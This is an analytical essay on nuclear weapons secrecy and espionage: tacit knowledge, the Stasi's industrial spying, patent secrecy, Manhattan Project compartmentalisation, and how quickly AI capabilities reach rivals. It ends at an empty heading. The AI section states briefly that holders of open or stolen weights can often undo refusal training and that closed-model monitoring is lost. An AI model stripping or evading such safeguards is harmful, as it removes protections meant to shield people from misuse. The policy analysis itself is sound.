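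Livermore's computers were a more unusual advantage, since few small countries had anything like them in 1964. But they can't have been essential for a simple bomb, because Los Alamos had done its calculations with punched-card machines and hand-operated calculators.

The most serious limitation is that the team only produced a design on paper. Its report was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, but nobody tried to build the bomb. Three postdocs seem to have done roughly what Oppenheimer had once expected of a handful of theorists, with a lot of help from research published since. But the experiment did not test any of the practical work that followed the theory, which had surprised the planners of Los Alamos.

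### The argument from tacit knowledge

The Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi think this practical work is the main difficulty. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argue that designing and building a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice. If every country stopped designing weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the people with this knowledge would die without passing it on. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old drawings.

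MacKenzie and Spinardi's most original evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, many of them designers. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate explosions. Yet they said that the programs left out "major pieces of physics", and that they considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25% of it. They relied on what they called judgement to make up for these limits. One designer had tried to write it all down in a classified textbook, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

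The designers said that a new recruit with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the country had about fifty good designers, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Younger designers learned by working beside older ones and taking their results to them for review. Factories had a similar problem because documentation was never exact enough to guarantee an identical copy. Their staff learned to fill in what the specifications left out.

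The history of copied bombs fits this argument. When Khariton asked for 70 people for the Soviet design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. The British, who had their own Los Alamos veterans and a manual written from memory, planned in 1944 for a post-war atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 their programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon.

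Frank ran the experiment, but he would have agreed with some of this. He told audiences that people after the war had believed in a secret that could pass to another country on "a few pieces of paper". He said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

The experiment and the tacit knowledge argument both suggest that guarding design documents has limited value, although they are usually treated as opposed because the first makes the bomb look easy to build and the second makes it look hard. If three postdocs can replace the documents in three years, keeping them secret does not delay a rival much. A thief also gains little from the documents if they leave out most of what a builder needs. The main exception is the assurance that a design has worked, which can be stated in a few words and is easy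 to steal.

### Objections to the argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi raise several of the best objections themselves. One is that many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a motive to say that computers could not replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of designers who favoured a ban also accepted the importance of judgement, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

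A bigger problem is that nearly all the designers had worked on compact, highly refined weapons, in which small errors matter a lot. Several thought the physics of larger, simpler bombs left more room for error. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what it took to maintain the American arsenal in 1990, but much weaker evidence of what it takes to build a first bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device "reasonably quickly".

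The record of first tests also counts against the strong form of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. They acknowledge that every country that had followed the United States by 1995 seemed to have succeeded on its first attempt. If the missing skills were so hard to acquire, some of those tests should have failed. The long programmes before the tests do not show how hard design was, because these countries were making their fissile material at the same time. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this makes it impossible to estimate how long design alone takes.

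Kemp's work on centrifuges suggests that engineers can often rebuild tacit knowledge fairly fast. In MIT News' *Scott Kemp on rethinking nuclear security efforts*, he says that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. His impression probably differs from MacKenzie and Spinardi's because he had talked to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, whereas they relied on experts at the most advanced laboratories. But Kemp's result may not carry over to weapon design, because a centrifuge can fail many times in a workshop without anybody noticing and a bomb can't.

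*Constraining potential bomb builders*, a reader's letter in Physics Today, points out that a policy of watching people with tacit knowledge would also need censorship, because they can publish what they have learned. The reader thought this would divide the world into people who are allowed to know and people who are not.

Iraq is the best evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. The Iraqis searched the open literature thoroughly, had plenty of computing power and bought much of the equipment they wanted. By 1991 they had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but had not settled on one they could build. This may be partly because they were attempting something harder than the Livermore team. They probably wanted a bomb that would fit on a missile, and the Livermore design was too big for that.

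MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute Iraq's lack of a finished bomb design to a shortage of skilled people. Hymans (2012) argues instead that programmes in developing countries were slow because rulers undermined the professionalism of their scientists and engineers. Iraq's case fits both explanations, because a badly managed programme also fails to build up skills.

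## Statistical studies of espionage, secrecy and nuclear assistance

We can't tell from a single case such as Iraq whether bomb programmes usually stall because of a lack of skill or bad management. Political scientists have tried to answer such questions by comparing many countries. Economists have far more data, though not about bombs, and have used them to measure the effects of spying and secrecy on industries, companies and patents.

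### Does nuclear assistance spread the bomb?

In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig found that countries that received what he calls sensitive assistance (help with enriching uranium, separating plutonium or designing weapons) were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar countries that did not. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation and found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced military threats.

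Kroenig had few cases to work with, so his results depend heavily on a handful of countries. Montgomery cites Kroenig's count of at least 14 sensitive nuclear transfers between 1958 and 2002. China, Israel, Pakistan and Libya all received such help, and all but Libya built bombs.

Both studies also have to separate aid from ambition, which is as hard with many countries as with ten. Suppose that half of the countries that want a bomb build one, whether or not they get help, and that countries that don't want one never do. If the ambitious countries get most of the help, the figures might look like this:

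| | Countries | Want a bomb | Build one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received help | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Received no help | 10 | 2 | 1 |

The countries with help are four times as likely to build a bomb, even though the help makes no difference. Researchers can adjust for things that make a bomb attractive, such as hostile neighbours, but they can't measure how much a government wants one. This is a particular problem for Fuhrmann, since a government considering a bomb has good reason to sign a peaceful nuclear agreement first. He thinks countries often become interested in a bomb because peaceful nuclear technology has made one feasible. Both could be true, and researchers can't tell from the agreements alone which is more common.

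Weakness biases the comparison in the opposite direction, as it did among the ten later programmes. In *Stop Helping Me* (2013), Montgomery argues that assistance often fails to speed up programmes and sometimes slows them down. One of his reasons is that personal dictatorships, other than military ones, seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they govern badly. If these dictatorships also seek more help, that adds to the bias.

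Kroenig and Montgomery disagree less than they seem to, because Kroenig asks whether a country gets the bomb and Montgomery mostly asks how fast. Help could persuade a government to continue a programme it would otherwise have dropped, but also commit its engineers to a poor design. Montgomery also counts how other countries respond, and thinks that, on balance, Khan's help slowed his customers' programmes. Montgomery's question is more relevant to estimating the time saved, though he relies heavily on the Khan network, which was an unusual case.

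Hymans would rank management above both foreign help and technical skill, which fits the poor record of projects launched since 1970. His explanation also makes the evidence on aid harder to interpret, because a ruler who distrusts his own engineers may prefer to buy from abroad. Montgomery similarly thinks Khan's customers were looking for shortcuts because they lacked confidence in their own industry.

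But knowing the result makes it hard to judge management fairly, since a failed programme almost always looks badly run. Pakistan's programme had little oversight of Khan and a damaging rivalry between its uranium and plutonium teams, but still produced a bomb. If it had failed, these problems would probably be the standard explanation.

### East German industrial espionage

There is much better data on East German spying. The Stasi, the East German security ministry, had informants in many Western companies and relied on them more as the West tightened its embargo on advanced technology. Its foreign intelligence branch recorded the scientific and technical information they sent in a database, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the database to estimate how much the spying helped East German industry.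 An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the method in detail.

They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They calculated its growth roughly as follows:

productivity growth = growth in output per worker − 0.33 × growth in capital per worker

For example, if output per worker rises by 9% and capital per worker by 12%, productivity rises by 9 − 12/3 = 5%. Nobody had recorded how much capital each industry had, so Glitz and Meyersson estimated it from investment since 1950, assuming that 6% wore out each year. Converting East German output into Western money was also difficult, but errors in the conversion would mostly affect the level of productivity, and the study relies on changes in productivity.

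The database covers 189,725 items received between 1968 and 1989. Stasi staff tagged each with keywords, such as "microelectronics", "metallurgy" or "IBM". Glitz and Meyersson assigned as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industries, then counted an item towards every industry for which it had a keyword. In this way they matched 151,627 items to at least one industry, and 100,279 of these counted towards computers and electronics.

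They then found that an industry that received more information over three years, relative to its output, gained more on its West German counterpart in productivity over the next three. In the 2017 version, an extra 1.4 items per million euros of output (one standard deviation) narrowed the productivity gap by about 7%. The effect in the published version is slightly larger, according to ITIF (2022), an American think tank.

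The published paper estimates that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. According to figures in the 2017 version, East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry in 1989, so without the spying it would have been about 30% as productive. The spying therefore closed about 7% of the gap that would otherwise have existed, or about 12% if one measures the gap in logarithms, as the study does. The estimate seems to depend a lot on the method of calculation, since the 2017 version put the reduction at only about 6%.

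Spying did not let East Germany catch up with West Germany, even in computers and electronics, the industry the Stasi cared about most. West German productivity in that industry was 376% higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. The 2017 version estimates that it would have been 562% higher in 1989 without espionage.

### Did the spying cause the gains?

The main reason for doubt is that the Stasi did not choose its targets at random. Companies could order the information they wanted. In November 1986, the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 several informants delivered material that partly met the request. A company that knows exactly what it needs may be about to improve anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. The bias could also run the other way, because West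 German industries that were innovating quickly had more for spies to steal and were also pulling further ahead.

Glitz and Meyersson tried to address this by using changes in the flow of information that the Stasi probably did not plan. One test used only the information expected from informants already in place in 1970. Another used the drop in information after productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both tests gave larger effects than the main estimate, although the differences could be due to chance. The second test assumes that West Germany did not catch more spies in the industries that were advancing fastest, and Glitz and Meyersson found no sign that it did.

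They also checked whether the information sent to East Germany seemed to help 18 other developed countries that never received it. None of these countries showed a convincing gain. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the estimates for Japan, Portugal and the United States were at least as large as the one for East Germany and were statistically insignificant only because they were so imprecise. However, the average across all the countries was close to zero.

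Most of the benefit seems to have come from a few very good items. From 1980 the Stasi graded much of what it received, and it rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". These had by far the largest estimated effect, while Glitz and Meyersson detected no effect from items graded average or "valuable". Items with low grades also seemed to help, so the benefit didn't rise steadily with the grade.

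Spying also helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level, and had no clear effect in the industries furthest behind. This fits the history of the bomb fairly well. Soviet physicists could use what Fuchs sent because they were already skilled, whereas Libya could do very little with its weapon documents.

### Stealing in place of research

The historian Kristie Macrakis argues that the Stasi's technical espionage ultimately failed, partly because East Germany put resources into stealing technology at the expense of developing its own. The statistics support part of her argument, since East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the 2017 estimates, an extra 1.4 items of information per million euros of output was associated with a drop in patenting equal to about half the average rate.

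Patents may have fallen more than research did, since engineers copying an IBM computer have less to patent even if they work just as hard. But if research did fall, the loss cancelled only part of the gain from espionage. In the 2017 simulation, East Germany would have done more research without spies, but this would have made up for only about a quarter of what it lost by not having them.

These results are difficult to apply to a single state project. Productivity is an average over thousands of products, and almost any useful improvement raises it a little. A bomb project has one goal and a critical path, so we can't use the study to estimate how many years a spy like Fuchs saved. The finding that a few items provided most of the benefit is more useful, because it suggests that the 10,000 pages the Soviets received are a poor measure of how much they gained.

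East Germany also wanted to improve products its factories already made, while the Soviet Union had to build a new industry. Research may have suffered less in the Soviet project than in East Germany, since copying the American bomb slowed work on a better Soviet design but did not stop it.

### Theft from American companies

Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known incidents of espionage against American companies, mostly from court cases and reports of computer intrusions. China was the beneficiary in about 80% of them. They followed the companies before and after each incident and found that revenue and spending on research and development were about 40% lower within five years of a successful theft.

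Companies already in trouble might be easier to steal from, so the theft might not be what caused their later decline. To check, Kao and Tadepalli looked at failed attempts. In one, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded trade secrets to take to a new job in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. The companies targeted in failed attempts showed no similar decline.

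This is a good test, but companies that stop thieves may be better run than those that don't. The sample also includes only thefts that somebody discovered and made public. The most damaging thefts are probably more likely to reach court, so the typical loss may be well below 40%.

American exports in the industries targeted by espionage fell by 60% over ten years, but Chinese exports in the same industries did not rise overall. So the victim's losses are a poor estimate of the thief's gains. Exports are an incomplete measure of those gains, however, because Chinese companies could have used what they stole to sell more at home.

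These cases resemble a state project less than the East German ones do. Some of the stolen secrets were not technical. For example, an employee of an American sprinkler company passed its pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut the company. When the Soviet Union copied an American bomb, the United States still had its own bombs but lost its monopoly.

### American patent secrecy in the Second World War

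In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret if disclosure might harm national defence. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 such orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, covering radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and much else. An inventor who disobeyed could lose the patent and, from 1941, go to prison for up to two years. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used these orders to study how well secrecy worked and what harm it did.

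Reviewers from four agencies examined sensitive patent applications, and any one agency could have an invention made secret. All four had to agree to lift a secrecy order early, so most orders stayed in force until the Patent Office cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

To test whether the orders kept inventions hidden, Gross tracked 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent application filed between 1940 and 1945, nearly 100 of them in secret applications. He counted how often they appeared each year in the text of other patents and in the books that Google has scanned. Until 1945 the words from secret patents spread no faster than the others. Their use jumped that year and stayed higher for at least ten years. In the books, words from patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such jump.

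The secrecy orders therefore seem to have coincided with real public silence, but they may not have been its only cause. The military was also classifying its own work, and censors were asking newspapers to avoid sensitive subjects. Most of these inventions would probably have stayed out of print for part of the war even without Patent Office orders.

The study also measures only what was published. Fuchs and Hall passed on the implosion design in 1945 without publishing any of it, so a similar test on the Manhattan Project could have shown near-perfect secrecy while the Soviet Union was reading its documents. Gross left out the project's patents because they stayed secret after the others were released. His results are better evidence about rivals who depended on published work, as Germany largely did, than about rivals with spies.

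### What patent secrecy did to later invention

Gross compared inventions that stayed secret for different lengths of time, because secret patents were more important than average and comparing them directly with public ones would be misleading. Nearly all the secrecy orders ended together, so an application from 1940 usually stayed secret for years and one from 1945 only for months. He checked whether later patents cited each secret patent, and compared the results with those for public patents from the same year and field.

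Among companies without government contracts for war research, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The 1940 patents lost citations mainly from inventions that others would have filed three or four years after the original. Later inventors cited the two groups about equally often, so secrecy seems to have prevented one generation of follow-on work without permanently suppressing the ideas.

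This comparison would be wrong if officials had become more selective during the war, since the later secret patents would then have been better. Gross found little sign of that. A more serious problem is that American patents began listing earlier inventions only in 1947, so the citations miss most of what happened during the war. His count of new words, which does cover those years, gave similar results.

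Companies also moved away from the fields in which they had received secrecy orders. Gross estimates that a company whose wartime applications in a field were all made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a company with hardly any made secret, after allowing for their patenting records in the early 1930s. The difference was largest for small companies and for those without war research contracts. Secrecy may not explain all of the difference, because some of these inventions were useful mainly in wartime and the companies might have left those fields anyway.

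Secrecy also kept some products off the market. In its 1944 and 1946 catalogues, the chemical company Du Pont listed about 10% of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents but almost none of those from secret patents. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Gross found no detectable loss of citations for companies with war research contracts. These companies could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, and they had a government customer for the results. In both respects they resembled the Manhattan Project much more than companies without such contracts did. His estimates therefore suggest that secrecy does the most harm when it cuts off inventors outside a project, and they are only weak evidence that it slows the people inside.

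## What secrecy cost the projects that practised it

Patent records can't show whether secrecy slowed the scientists inside the Manhattan Project. Most of the evidence comes from people who worked there, and many of them had taken sides in the argument over secrecy. Szilard, who had campaigned harder than anyone for secrecy in 1939 and 1940, became one of its best-known critics. His positions were consistent, because he had wanted to hide results from Germany and now objected that the government was hiding them from other physicists on the project.

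### The report in the safe

In July 1941 the British MAUD report concluded that an atomic bomb was possible. Its reception in the United States looks like a clear case of secrecy hurting its own side. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British project, flew there in late August, officially to discuss radar. According to Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, his real task was to find out why the Americans were ignoring the British findings. He discovered that Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, had put them in his safe without showing them to the other members. Oliphant, who called Briggs "inarticulate and unimpressive", then went to see Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, and they pressed the case in Washington.

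Briggs probably delayed the Americans by only weeks or a few months when he locked the British report in his safe, since Bush had already seen a draft in July. But Briggs had also received the British committee's minutes, and American scientists might have realised sooner that a bomb was feasible if they had read those.

It is less clear that secrecy was to blame. Briggs may have been overcautious with an ally's secret papers, or he may not have understood their importance. He supported the work itself. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, a review from the spring of 1941, Compton recommended a much greater effort over the next six months and noted that Briggs had urged the same.

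### Szilard's eighteen months

On 10 December 1945 Szilard told a Senate committee that security policy had delayed the bomb by 18 months and so prevented its use against Germany. Leviero's newspaper report on that day's news, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, describes Szilard's main example. In 1940 Fermi and Szilard were studying fission at Columbia, where Harold Urey was studying enrichment. From that autumn, security rules prevented the two groups from talking freely.

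Szilard says in his 1944 memorandum *Proposed Conversation with Bush* that his group had already made the measurements that showed a small bomb was possible, but did not realise it because they had too little contact with Urey. British physicists, who could discuss both groups' subjects with each other, realised it first. The following year, Szilard told senators that if the Americans had reached the same conclusion in autumn 1940, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

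This example can't account for 18 months. The Americans heard from the British in the middle of 1941, only about nine months after Szilard thought they should have known. They would also have needed some of those nine months to check the idea. The British committee was set up in spring 1940 and did not finish its report until July 1941, even though British physicists could talk freely. Fermi also may not have been looking for a bomb. Oliphant recalled that when he visited him in 1941, Fermi only wanted to know whether a reactor would work.

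Szilard's memorandum also blames a good many things besides secrecy:

| Complaint | Time lost, according to Szilard | Was secrecy the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia's fission and enrichment groups had too little contact | Autumn 1940 to mid-1941 | Probably in part |
| The government provided too little money and blocked arrangements with industry | October 1939 to December 1941 | Probably not |
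| The Chicago laboratory could not order its own materials | No figure, but it "nearly wrecked" the work there | No |
| The Army chose an engineering firm that the scientists thought unsuitable | Four months | No |
| Physicists outside the enrichment projects knew too little to invent better methods | Impossible to know | Yes |

He also complained more broadly that officials gave authority to people who knew only what others told them. Secrecy made this worse by preventing scientists from discussing decisions with each other, so they could not object together. But the Army could have ignored their advice just as easily without secrecy.

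Some of Szilard's judgements were too gloomy. In February 1944 he gave the Hanford reactors hardly more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time, and he reported similar doubts about the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Both worked. Two successes at even odds don't prove much, but they suggest the decisions he criticised were not as bad as he thought.

He conceded that nobody could say which inventions the project had missed. The centrifuge is the best candidate, but no reliable one existed until 1953, so freer discussion might not have produced one before the war ended.

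Szilard also had reasons to blame the Army, which had refused to develop his design for a reactor cooled by liquid bismuth. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* quotes an official who wanted him watched "until we know for certain that he is 100% reliable". Wellerstein traces the idea that secrecy was counterproductive largely to Szilard and other scientists campaigning in late 1945, when Congress was deciding who should control atomic energy. Szilard may still have been right, but his figure of 18 months came from a political argument, and he called his date for an earlier bomb his "best guess".

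### Groves's defence and Oppenheimer's exception

Groves thought that compartmentalisation made the project faster, and argued in his memoirs that it made people "stick to their knitting". Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, writes that Groves understood that the scientists' contribution was crucial but only one of many parts of the project. Szilard wanted 10 to 20% of the scientific staff to be free to pursue ideas they considered essential. Groves, who had factories to finish, could have seen this as a source of endless changes to the plans.

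Groves was defending a system he had built, and he also had a stake in the political argument. Time's *The Atomic Age* reports that he told the Senate committee he wanted bombs to remain "under complete governmental control" until there was a workable international policy.

Oppenheimer persuaded him to make an important exception and let the scientific staff at Los Alamos discuss their work with each other, including at a weekly colloquium. Time reports that Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that some secrecy was obviously necessary, though he also defended the gossip of scientists.

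Recruitment was part of the reason for the exception. According to Gosling, Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists Oppenheimer wanted, objected to his early plan for a military laboratory. Groves and James Conant, Bush's deputy, had to promise that it would stay civilian at first. A stricter laboratory might have failed to recruit some of its best people.

Nobody ran a second Los Alamos under Groves's normal rules, so we can't measure what the discussions achieved. They also had a drawback, because the laboratory with the most open discussion lost the bomb design to spies. Fuchs would have known about implosion from his own job, but Hall was more junior and may have learned more from hearing about his colleagues' work.

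Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, describes in *Los Alamos From Below* taking over a group of Army technicians who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, they worked nights, invented better methods and solved nine problems in three months.

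That is nine times as fast, but other things had changed besides the secrecy. The technicians' previous supervisor had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anybody, and the group had since started running several problems through the machines at once. Feynman may not have remembered the figures exactly, since he also quotes a colleague saying that the group was producing "nearly two problems a month". The technicians probably did work better once they knew what their work was for, but we can't tell from this story how much better.

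### The danger at Oak Ridge

Feynman also told a story about safety at Oak Ridge, where workers knew very little about what they were making. One told the Nuclear Museum that they never used the word "uranium" and called it "tube alloy" instead. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring how enriched the uranium was, but the Oak Ridge staff kept getting the measurements wrong. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on going to help. The Army resisted because it wanted to keep what Los Alamos knew in one place.

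At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium dissolved in water. When he asked, they said they would handle enriched uranium the same way. The Army knew how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. But water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation.

Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could be stored safely, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the results. He found the storage even worse than Segrè had reported, with boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff a list of rules without any physics. Feynman replied that they could not follow rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless he could explain the physics to them.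 The colonel agreed, and the engineers then began making their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

Feynman told this story decades later to entertain people. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, but not the details of the story. He probably exaggerated when he said the plant would have "blown up", since a burst of radiation was more likely. Even so, the story is better evidence against compartmentalisation than the complaints about delay. Oak Ridge lacked a specific fact that Los Alamos had, the Army's rules kept Los Alamos from sharing it, and the danger was discovered only because Segrè visited about something else. He was in time because the plant had made very little enriched uranium by then.

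### Putting a number on the delay

The quantity to estimate resembles the time saved by espionage:

delay = (date of actual success) − (date of success with freer discussion inside the project)

To estimate the second date, a historian would have to find the occasions when one group needed something another group already knew. For each, the records would have to show when the knowledge existed, when it reached the group that needed it, and whether a security rule had delayed it. Only delays on the critical path would count. The historian would also have to subtract from those delays any time that Groves's rules saved by keeping people from distracting each other.

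The record covers only the knowledge that eventually got through. It can't show the ideas people might have had if they had heard about a problem. Feynman gives an example of what the project may have missed. While touring the Chicago groups to learn about their work, he made a chance suggestion that helped one group solve a problem in half an hour after three months of work on it.

The cases that are known make a delay of some months believable, but not one of 18.

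### Decisions that few people could discuss

Secrecy also kept people out of decisions. As a senator investigating war spending, Harry Truman asked about the project's plants in 1943 and dropped the matter at Stimson's request. He learned what they were for only when he became President in April 1945, less than four months before Hiroshima. That July, Szilard and about 70 others at Chicago signed a petition asking him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on published terms. They could not publish it, and Truman apparently never saw it. He might have made the same decision with wider advice, but he received little from outside a small circle.

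The clearest political damage was the break with Britain. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 barred the US government from sharing almost any information about bombs and fissile material with other countries. Roosevelt had promised Churchill in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the promise, and American officials could not at first find their own copy of it. Brien McMahon, the senator who sponsored the Act, reportedly said later that he would not have pushed for such a law if he had known about the promise. So Congress broke an agreement partly because the government had kept it secret. Britain then had to repeat work it had helped to start, and tested its own bomb in 1952.

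The Nunn May affair made Congress less willing to share information. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with papers that exposed Nunn May's spying in Canada. The public learned of the spy ring in February 1946, while senators were still working on McMahon's bill. McMahon's first draft had a section on the "dissemination" of information, which became a section on its "control" in the final Act.

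The affair also hurt the case for international control of atomic energy, which the American government proposed to the United Nations that June. It was harder to argue for sharing knowledge with the Soviet Union just after catching its spies. But the plan would probably have failed even if Nunn May had never spied. The Soviet government objected to the inspections and to giving up its veto over penalties, and Stalin had already ordered his own bomb.

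### People the system drove out

Some scientists lost their careers because of security policy. Wellerstein describes how Groves, on fairly weak suspicions, revoked the draft deferment of Oppenheimer's student Rossi Lomanitz, and how Oppenheimer's brother Frank was later blacklisted from research. Oppenheimer himself lost his security clearance in 1954.

The United States directly helped a rival when it drove out Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. Qian had helped found the institute's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and had advised the American military during the war. In 1950 the government withdrew his clearance, alleging that he had been a Communist in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him. The immigration service ordered his deportation, but the government kept him in the country for five years so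 that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955, as part of a deal for American prisoners in China. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy, called driving him out "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian became the leading figure in China's missile programme, and in October 1966 China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

Keeping Qian for five years could make the secrets he knew less useful, but it could not take away his skill in rocketry or in running a large research programme. China would probably have built missiles without him, since the Soviet Union also supplied missiles and training in the late 1950s, and he might eventually have chosen to go home anyway. His case shows a cost that a security office can easily overlook, because it records the removal of a suspect but not the work he later does for someone else.

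### When the reasons for secrecy have gone

Wellerstein argues in his history of American nuclear secrecy that secrecy systems outlast the reasons for creating them. The Manhattan Project's leaders adopted their secrecy rules to beat Germany. The rules stayed after Germany's defeat, first to hold back the Soviet Union and later to stop other countries from getting the bomb. By then the system had its own laws, offices and clearances. According to FAS, later secret programmes copied the project's compartmentalisation, hidden budgets and habit of telling Congress as little as possible. The government finished releasing the project's official history only about seventy years after the war, and the CIA still removed some details of wartime spying on enemy science.

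However, a secret can still be worth keeping after the original reason for it is gone. Details that no longer mattered to the Soviet Union after 1949 could still have helped a country starting from nothing. Wellerstein's argument is strongest where officials kept a rule without asking whether anybody still needed it.

Some of the wartime secrecy does seem to have been worth the delays it caused. In a race, secrecy increases a project's lead only if it delays the rival more than the project itself. Keeping results out of journals met this condition fairly easily, since it slowed the Americans little and hid Fermi's graphite measurement from Germany. Keeping Fermi and Urey apart is much harder to defend, because German intelligence had nobody at Columbia who could have made use of their conversations. But Groves could not have known that in 1942. He thought Germany might be ahead, and a leak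 that persuaded Hitler to fund a full bomb project could have been disastrous. Losing a few months to prevent that was reasonable, at least until the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg in November 1944 and found out how little the Germans had done.

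## How quickly AI knowledge reaches rivals

It is easier to measure how soon rivals catch up in AI than it was with the bomb, because companies release their models and anybody can test them. The leading American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their best models closed, so customers can use them over the internet but can't download them. Other companies, most of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. On most tests in 2026, the best open-weight models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

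### From the bomb to AI

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. A company sets these numbers by training, which means running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the weights until the model performs well. The five kinds of knowledge that a bomb programme needed all have rough counterparts in AI:

| Kind of knowledge | Atomic bomb | AI |
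|---|---|---|
| That it is feasible | Hiroshima | A model that can do something new |
| Which route works | The plutonium route; graphite as a moderator | Research ideas, such as a better training method |
| How to run the processes | Operating reactors and enrichment plants | Preparing data; keeping thousands of chips working together |
| The design | Drawings of the implosion bomb | Model weights, though these are really the finished product |
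| Tacit knowledge | The judgement of experienced designers | A sense of which experiments are worth running |

A company that sells a model can't hide what the model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other companies had reasoning models within months, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The essay suggests that rivals put more effort into copying a result once they know somebody has achieved it, much as Stalin did after Hiroshima.

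How much a stolen research idea would help a rival depends on what the rival lacks. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* connects this to the scaling hypothesis, the view that existing methods will produce extremely powerful AI once companies make the models big enough. If that is right, a rival mostly needs money and chips, and there may be no AI equivalent of the implosion design for a spy to steal. If progress depends on new ideas, a spy could pass one on in a few pages. Engineering details would be worth stealing in either case, since even keen supporters of the hypothesis expect existing methods to need a lot of tweaking.

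Researchers call their judgement about which problems to work on "taste", and a spy can't easily copy it. The same essay cites a report that advanced doctoral students in computer science at Berkeley have much better taste than beginners, and that professors have better taste still. This suggests that taste takes years to learn, but it doesn't show that the leading company has much more of it than its closest rival, which can also hire people with years of experience.

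### Stolen weights and stolen plans

The Soviet Union had the American bomb plans in 1945 but had to wait until 1949 for enough plutonium. Someone who stole the weights of a leading AI model could use the model as soon as they had suitable chips.

Testers legally do with open-weight models what a thief would do with stolen ones. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. Running such a model is cheap compared with training one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. A thief might have more trouble than CAISI did, because a closed model may rely on software that its developer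 has never released, but this is a much smaller obstacle than a lack of plutonium.

The developer also loses control of the model. AISI points out that companies can monitor the users of a closed model and ban those who misuse it, but nobody can do this for a model people run on their own machines. Anyone with the weights can also often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

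On the other hand, a stolen model soon goes out of date. A rival seven months behind would catch up at once by stealing the best current model, but the weights wouldn't show it how to make the next one. The rival could use the stolen model to write code, run research or produce training data, so some of the benefit would last after better models came out, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

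### Is computing power the new plutonium?

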